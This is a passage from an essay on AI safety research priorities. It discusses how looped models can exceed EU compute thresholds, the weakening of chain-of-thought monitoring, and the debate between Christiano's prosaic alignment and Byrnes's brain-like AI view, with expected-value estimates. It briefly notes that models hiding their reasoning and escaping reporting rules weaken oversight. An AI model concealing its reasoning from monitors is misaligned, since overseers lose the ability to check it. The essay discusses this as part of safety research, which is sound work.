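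Looped models cause the opposite error. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 10 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well under the threshold. If 8 billion of those weights sit in a block that runs ten times per token, the model does as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 82 billion weights. Training it in full then takes about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

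The threshold for systemic risk also affects monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Korbak and colleagues asked for published evaluations, whereas the EU's code of practice calls for a filing with the EU's AI Office. The code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so a design that is more efficient and harder to read could fall outside the reporting rule when regulators most need the report.

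### Work on today's systems or prepare for the next

Researchers disagree about how much to invest in methods that may not last. In his 2016 essay "Prosaic AI alignment", Paul Christiano argued for working on systems like the existing ones, because developers might reach human-level AI by scaling up known techniques, without any deep new insight into intelligence. That could happen soon, which would leave little time to prepare. He also argued that researchers can already run experiments on these techniques, and he expected much of the work to remain useful even if the final design was different.

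The essay appeared a year before the transformer, so later work has partly tested that expectation. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained small networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. OpenAI later used the same approach to train language models. The approach worked with a completely different architecture because it needed only behaviour that people could compare.

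Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, disagrees. In essays from 2025 he argued that the most dangerous systems will probably use a design nobody has invented yet, rather than being language models. They would learn continuously and pursue rewards somewhat as the brain does, without the imitation of human text that gives language models much of their behaviour. He also expects such a system to need relatively little computing power and to improve very quickly once it works, leaving almost no time for safety research that hasn't already begun. He therefore works on questions such as which reward functions would give it acceptable motives.

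People who favour work on current systems can reply that nobody can run experiments on a machine that doesn't exist, and that a detailed guess about its design will probably be wrong. They can add that safer language models could help with research on whatever comes next. Byrnes's side can answer that the brain is a working example, so the guess has some basis, and that experiments on the wrong kind of system can give false confidence. Chain-of-thought monitoring supports this last point, since it became a central safety method within a few years and is already weakening.

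People can disagree about whether to prepare for a new architecture because they differ on how likely today's design is to last and how much current safety work would carry over to a replacement. As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 70% chance that the systems that matter most will resemble today's, and that current work keeps 40% of its value if they don't. The expected value of current work is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. Suppose also that preparing for one particular new design is useful only if that design arrives, which has a 20% chance of happening if today's design is replaced. The expected value of preparation is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so each hour of it would have to be about 14 times as productive to be worth as much, which is possible in a field where very few people work. If today's design has only a 30% chance of lasting and current work would keep only 10% of its value,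 the expected values are 0.37 and 0.14, and preparation has to be only 2.6 times as productive.

Most of these numbers are guesses, but researchers can start to measure how much current safety work would carry over to a new architecture before anyone has to rely on the answer. They could repeat the experiments with Alice and Bob on looped models and on open-weight hybrids, which are now far larger and more capable than the recurrent models of 2024.
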